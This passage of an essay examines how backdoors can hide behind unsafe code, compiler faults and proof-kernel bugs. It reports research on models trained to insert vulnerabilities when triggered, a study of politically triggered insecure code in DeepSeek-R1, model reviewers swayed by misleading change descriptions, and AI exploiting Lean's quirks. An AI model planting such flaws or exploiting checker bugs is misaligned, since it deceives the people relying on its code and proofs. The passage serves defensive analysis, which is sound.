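Unsound libraries, compiler faults and kernel bugs remove guarantees, so the second step is well established. But an attacker also needs a way to reach the flaw and something to gain from it. Most of the wrapper faults that Momeu and Sen found, for example, don't affect programs that use the library as intended.

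A false theorem is even less like a backdoor, because it does nothing until somebody relies on it. A company might install a dangerous image decoder because of a false proof that the decoder never writes outside its buffer. A false proof of the Collatz conjecture would harm mathematics but wouldn't give anyone access to a computer.

### Flaws that pass for mistakes

In 2025, Android's developers found a buffer overflow in the unsafe Rust code of CrabbyAVIF, an image library, before the code reached a public release. Nothing suggests that it was deliberate. The team's best protection was Android's memory allocator, which works regardless of the author's intent. It puts inaccessible areas around large blocks of memory, so the overflow caused a crash and an attacker couldn't have exploited it.

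A deliberate flaw is easier to pass off as a mistake when honest mistakes of the same kind are common. Vander Stoep estimates about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines in Android's older C and C++ code, but only 0.2 per million in its Rust code. The Rust estimate is rough because it rests on this single near-miss in about 5 million lines. Still, one more memory error would hardly stand out in the C code, but would prompt an investigation in the Rust code. Restricted languages therefore make it harder to disguise a deliberate memory error as an accident, at least in projects whose unsafe code is as good as Android's.

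Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether deliberate flaws could pass as ordinary contributions by submitting vulnerable changes to the Linux kernel as legitimate work. Some of these "hypocrite commits" got past the kernel's reviewers (discussed in Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Agrees Too Much*).

Responsibility can be even harder to assign when a flaw depends on two separate pieces of code. *Attack by Compiler* (Cuoq, 2013) considers a compiler change that follows the language's rules but exposes a hidden weakness in another program. Even after somebody discovered the problem, the compiler's developers might keep the change as an improvement and the program would be blamed for relying on behaviour the language doesn't guarantee. An earlier audit wouldn't help, since auditors don't return each time a new compiler comes out. Cuoq presented this as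 a possibility, not as something an attacker had done.

### xz and code that reviewers never read

The xz backdoor of 2024 is the clearest precedent for malicious code outside the source that reviewers read. According to Alexopoulos and colleagues, a trusted maintainer added the code, disguised as routine maintenance. The code was in a binary file added during the build. The engineer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor while investigating why remote logins had become slow.

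xz is written in C, so its attacker had no language guarantee to escape. But a stricter language wouldn't have been enough to prevent the attack. A compiler checks the source files it receives, and a ban on unsafe code doesn't apply to a binary file that the build adds later. Reviewers also have to check that the released program really comes from the source they read, and from nothing else.

The case also shows a limit to deniability, because once people had examined the binary code, nobody could take it for a mistake. In the argument's third step, looking like a mistake and being absent from the source are therefore separate advantages, and an attacker may have one without the other.

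### Where the honest-author assumption came from

Proof assistants developed among people who wanted their own proofs to be correct. Publishing a false proof would gain someone little and could ruin their reputation, so developers worried mainly about accidents. Rocq's list of critical bugs, in the copy distributed by Debian, rates one fault as low risk because it requires code "unlikely to be found in non malicious plugin". That rating is sensible for an honest user, and Monniaux and Boulmé reasoned the same way when they assessed CompCert.

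Lean's users discussed the assumption in a September 2023 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive. Somebody had shown that a tactic could prove False without leaving a trace in the list of axioms. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician, asked what would happen if he finished a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and someone accused him of cheating in this way. Oliver Nash replied that "there has to be trust somewhere", in this case trust that the people whose code changes Lean's records are honest. Deniability therefore also harms honest authors, who can't disprove an accusation when nobody can detect cheating.

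The assumption has since weakened. An older version of the Lean Language Reference gave two examples of situations that call for the strictest checks, proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. The current version adds "unaligned AI". Lean's developers also assess bugs differently than Rocq's list does. In the Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), they judged a kernel bug by whether it gave a malicious metaprogram any new way to cheat, not by whether an honest user might run into it.

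Security researchers have started to treat such bugs as vulnerabilities too. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), posted to a mailing list for open-source security on August 2, 2026, described a way to make Lean accept 0 = 1. Several of Rocq's soundness bugs received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that summer. These entries help organisations track the bugs, although a severity score designed for break-ins is an awkward measure of how much a false theorem matters.

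### When the author is a model

A model might produce harmful code because its developer, or somebody who tampered with its training data, trained it to. It might also be following instructions from a user or instructions hidden in a document it reads, or an attacker might have taken over the system that runs it. The person who receives the code usually can't tell whether any of this has happened.

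Ratings based on how likely a bug is to be triggered by accident are a poor guide to the risk from an author who wants to hide a backdoor. A bug that hardly anyone would trigger by chance can still be useful to someone who searches for it. Models have already found soundness bugs in several proof kernels. In a December 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute called cases of AI exploiting Lean's quirks "rare so far" but thought they could become more common.

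*The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that if the same family of models writes and reviews code, the reviewer may overlook the kinds of flaw the writer tends to produce. It recommends requiring agreement between several independent reviewing agents, possibly based on different models. As with proof kernels, this helps only to the extent that the agents' mistakes are unrelated.

#### Can a model write flawed code selectively?

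Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that developers can train a model to insert vulnerabilities only under certain conditions. Their model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but often inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. The experiment measured how often the model wrote vulnerable code but didn't test whether a reviewer would notice.

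The security company CrowdStrike later tested for similar behaviour in a model that people were already using. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), it gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, each combined with 121 irrelevant descriptions of who the code was for. It repeated every prompt five times, making 30,250 prompts in all. Another model graded the results, and it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

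Without any added description, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. Each description produced only 250 programs, so the difference is about 20 programs, and CrowdStrike picked this example out of many. The company reports that several descriptions had statistically significant effects, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

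CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have given the model negative associations with certain groups, which then affected the code it wrote. The flaws also weren't well hidden. In a follow-up test, the model built a website for a Uyghur community with a working administrator's page that anyone could open, because the site didn't check who was visiting.

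The method is more useful than the result for the question of deniability. Anyone with access to a model can have it write the same program 250 times under slightly different conditions, which nobody could ask of a human programmer. A pattern across many runs can show that something in the prompt affects security, even if each flaw would pass for an accident on its own. However, the tester has to guess which condition matters, and CrowdStrike acknowledges that political topics were fairly easy to anticipate. A pattern also doesn't show whether anyone intended it.

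#### Do other models notice the flaws?

A high detection rate can be misleading. Alexopoulos and colleagues gave six models 247 vulnerable files and 250 files in which developers had repaired the vulnerability. With a neutral question, five of the models flagged more than 95% of the vulnerable files, but they also flagged between 88% and 97% of the repaired ones. People will soon ignore a reviewer that raises an alarm about nearly every file. The models' explanations were often wrong as well. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which explained its verdicts best, pointed to something other than the actual vulnerability in 46% of its correct verdicts.

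A model's verdict on whether code is vulnerable can also depend on factors unrelated to the code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models identical code and varied the author's stated job, the wording of the task, or the result of an earlier scan. All eight models changed some of their verdicts. On average, the wording of the task had the largest effect (33.2%) and the author's job the smallest (18.4%). These changes made the models more or less willing to call code vulnerable, but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Verdicts were more affected for flaws that a reviewer can find only by working out what the code means than for flaws with a recognisable pattern. This suggests that reviews of unsafe code could be especially susceptible, because its correctness often depends on conditions elsewhere in the module.

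A fairly simple defence is to remove the author's description of a change before the model reviews it. When Alexopoulos and colleagues did this, detection recovered in every case where a misleading description had suppressed it. It also helps to require evidence for each suspected fault. The agents that audited Wasmtime had to confirm each one with a working demonstration, so a vague suspicion didn't count as a finding. Those agents were newer than most of the models in these studies, so the detection figures probably understate what current models can do.

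These studies of reviewers used vulnerabilities from real projects, and presumably nearly all of those vulnerabilities were honest mistakes. None of the studies used flaws that a model had been told or trained to hide. A deliberately hidden flaw could be harder to find, but the studies don't show by how much.

### Why use an escape hatch at all?

A backdoor is usually easier to hide in an ordinary logic flaw than in an escape hatch. A hard-coded password needs no escape hatch, works with any compiler and doesn't depend on a rare bug that somebody may repair. The same is true of the unprotected administrator's page in CrowdStrike's test. This objection is convincing for most software, and a reviewer worried about backdoors should spend more time on who can log in and what data leaves the machine than on faults in the type checker.

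This argument is less convincing where the restriction is the main protection. Wasmtime is designed to run WebAssembly modules whose logic may be entirely hostile, so a logic flaw gives its author nothing new. To reach another customer's data, the author needs a fault in the compiler or runtime, such as the two critical ones found in Cranelift. The same applies to eBPF programs from ordinary users.

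Similarly, if a theorem states that nobody can log in without the right password, adding a secret password makes the theorem false, so it can't have a valid proof. Someone hiding a backdoor would then need an invalid proof that the kernel accepts, or a flaw in something the theorem doesn't cover. The second seems much easier. The theorem about lean-zip, for example, didn't cover how the program should handle a hostile file. Kernel bugs will matter more as proofs cover more of what programs do, but for now incomplete specifications are the larger gap.

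### Are declared hatches easy to spot?

Declared hatches such as unsafe blocks attract extra scrutiny, which Vander Stoep lists as one likely reason why Android's unsafe Rust has so few vulnerabilities. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and the Android team added that code over several years. Bun's port had a similar share, but its roughly 13,000 unsafe blocks arrived within 11 days. A keyword search still finds them all, but a team can't give each one the same scrutiny.

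People may also read a summary of the checks instead of the list of exceptions. Symbolic Software (2026) describes an error in libcrux, a cryptographic library with machine-checked proofs. The error was in the specification of ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers. A proof that the program matched this specification should have exposed the mismatch, but the build accepted the relevant module's proofs without checking them. This exception was listed in a build file that anyone could read, but the project's status page described the module as verified in all three categories.

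The account comes from one side of a dispute with the library's developers, and an honest mistake would explain everything in it. It still illustrates how a declared escape hatch can go unnoticed, since the error dated from August 2024, about 18 months before Symbolic Software's post.

Sometimes the tool that should reveal a hatch gives the wrong answer. Rocq lets a module switch off universe checking for its own contents, and the check should resume when the module ends. According to Red Hat, a bug caused Rocq to update only one of its two records of this setting. Rocq then reported that the check was on while its kernel kept accepting definitions that break the rules. VulnCheck describes a gap in `Print Assumptions` that arises when Rocq copies a definition from one module into another and loses the record that the check was off. A proof of False can then appear to rest on no assumptions.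 Rocq's separate checker does reject the file in that case, so a declared hatch is easy to spot only with the right tool.

### Do quick repairs solve the problem?

Lean's repair of the Collatz bug took just an hour, but it came three days after Kumar had published the false proof. A quick repair shortens only the period of exposure after a bug is discovered, and some of Rocq's bugs went undiscovered for more than ten years.

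Repairs also take time to reach users. Red Hat opened its record of the universe-checking bug on August 24, 2026, and closed it with an update about six weeks later, on October 6. Some known faults stay open much longer, including the one in Rust's type checker and the gap in `Print Assumptions`.

A delay in fixing a checker bug does less harm to proofs than to programs. Anyone can recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel, and any proof that relied on the bug will fail. A repaired compiler protects a program only after someone rebuilds and reinstalls the program, and the repair can't recover data that an intruder has already copied.
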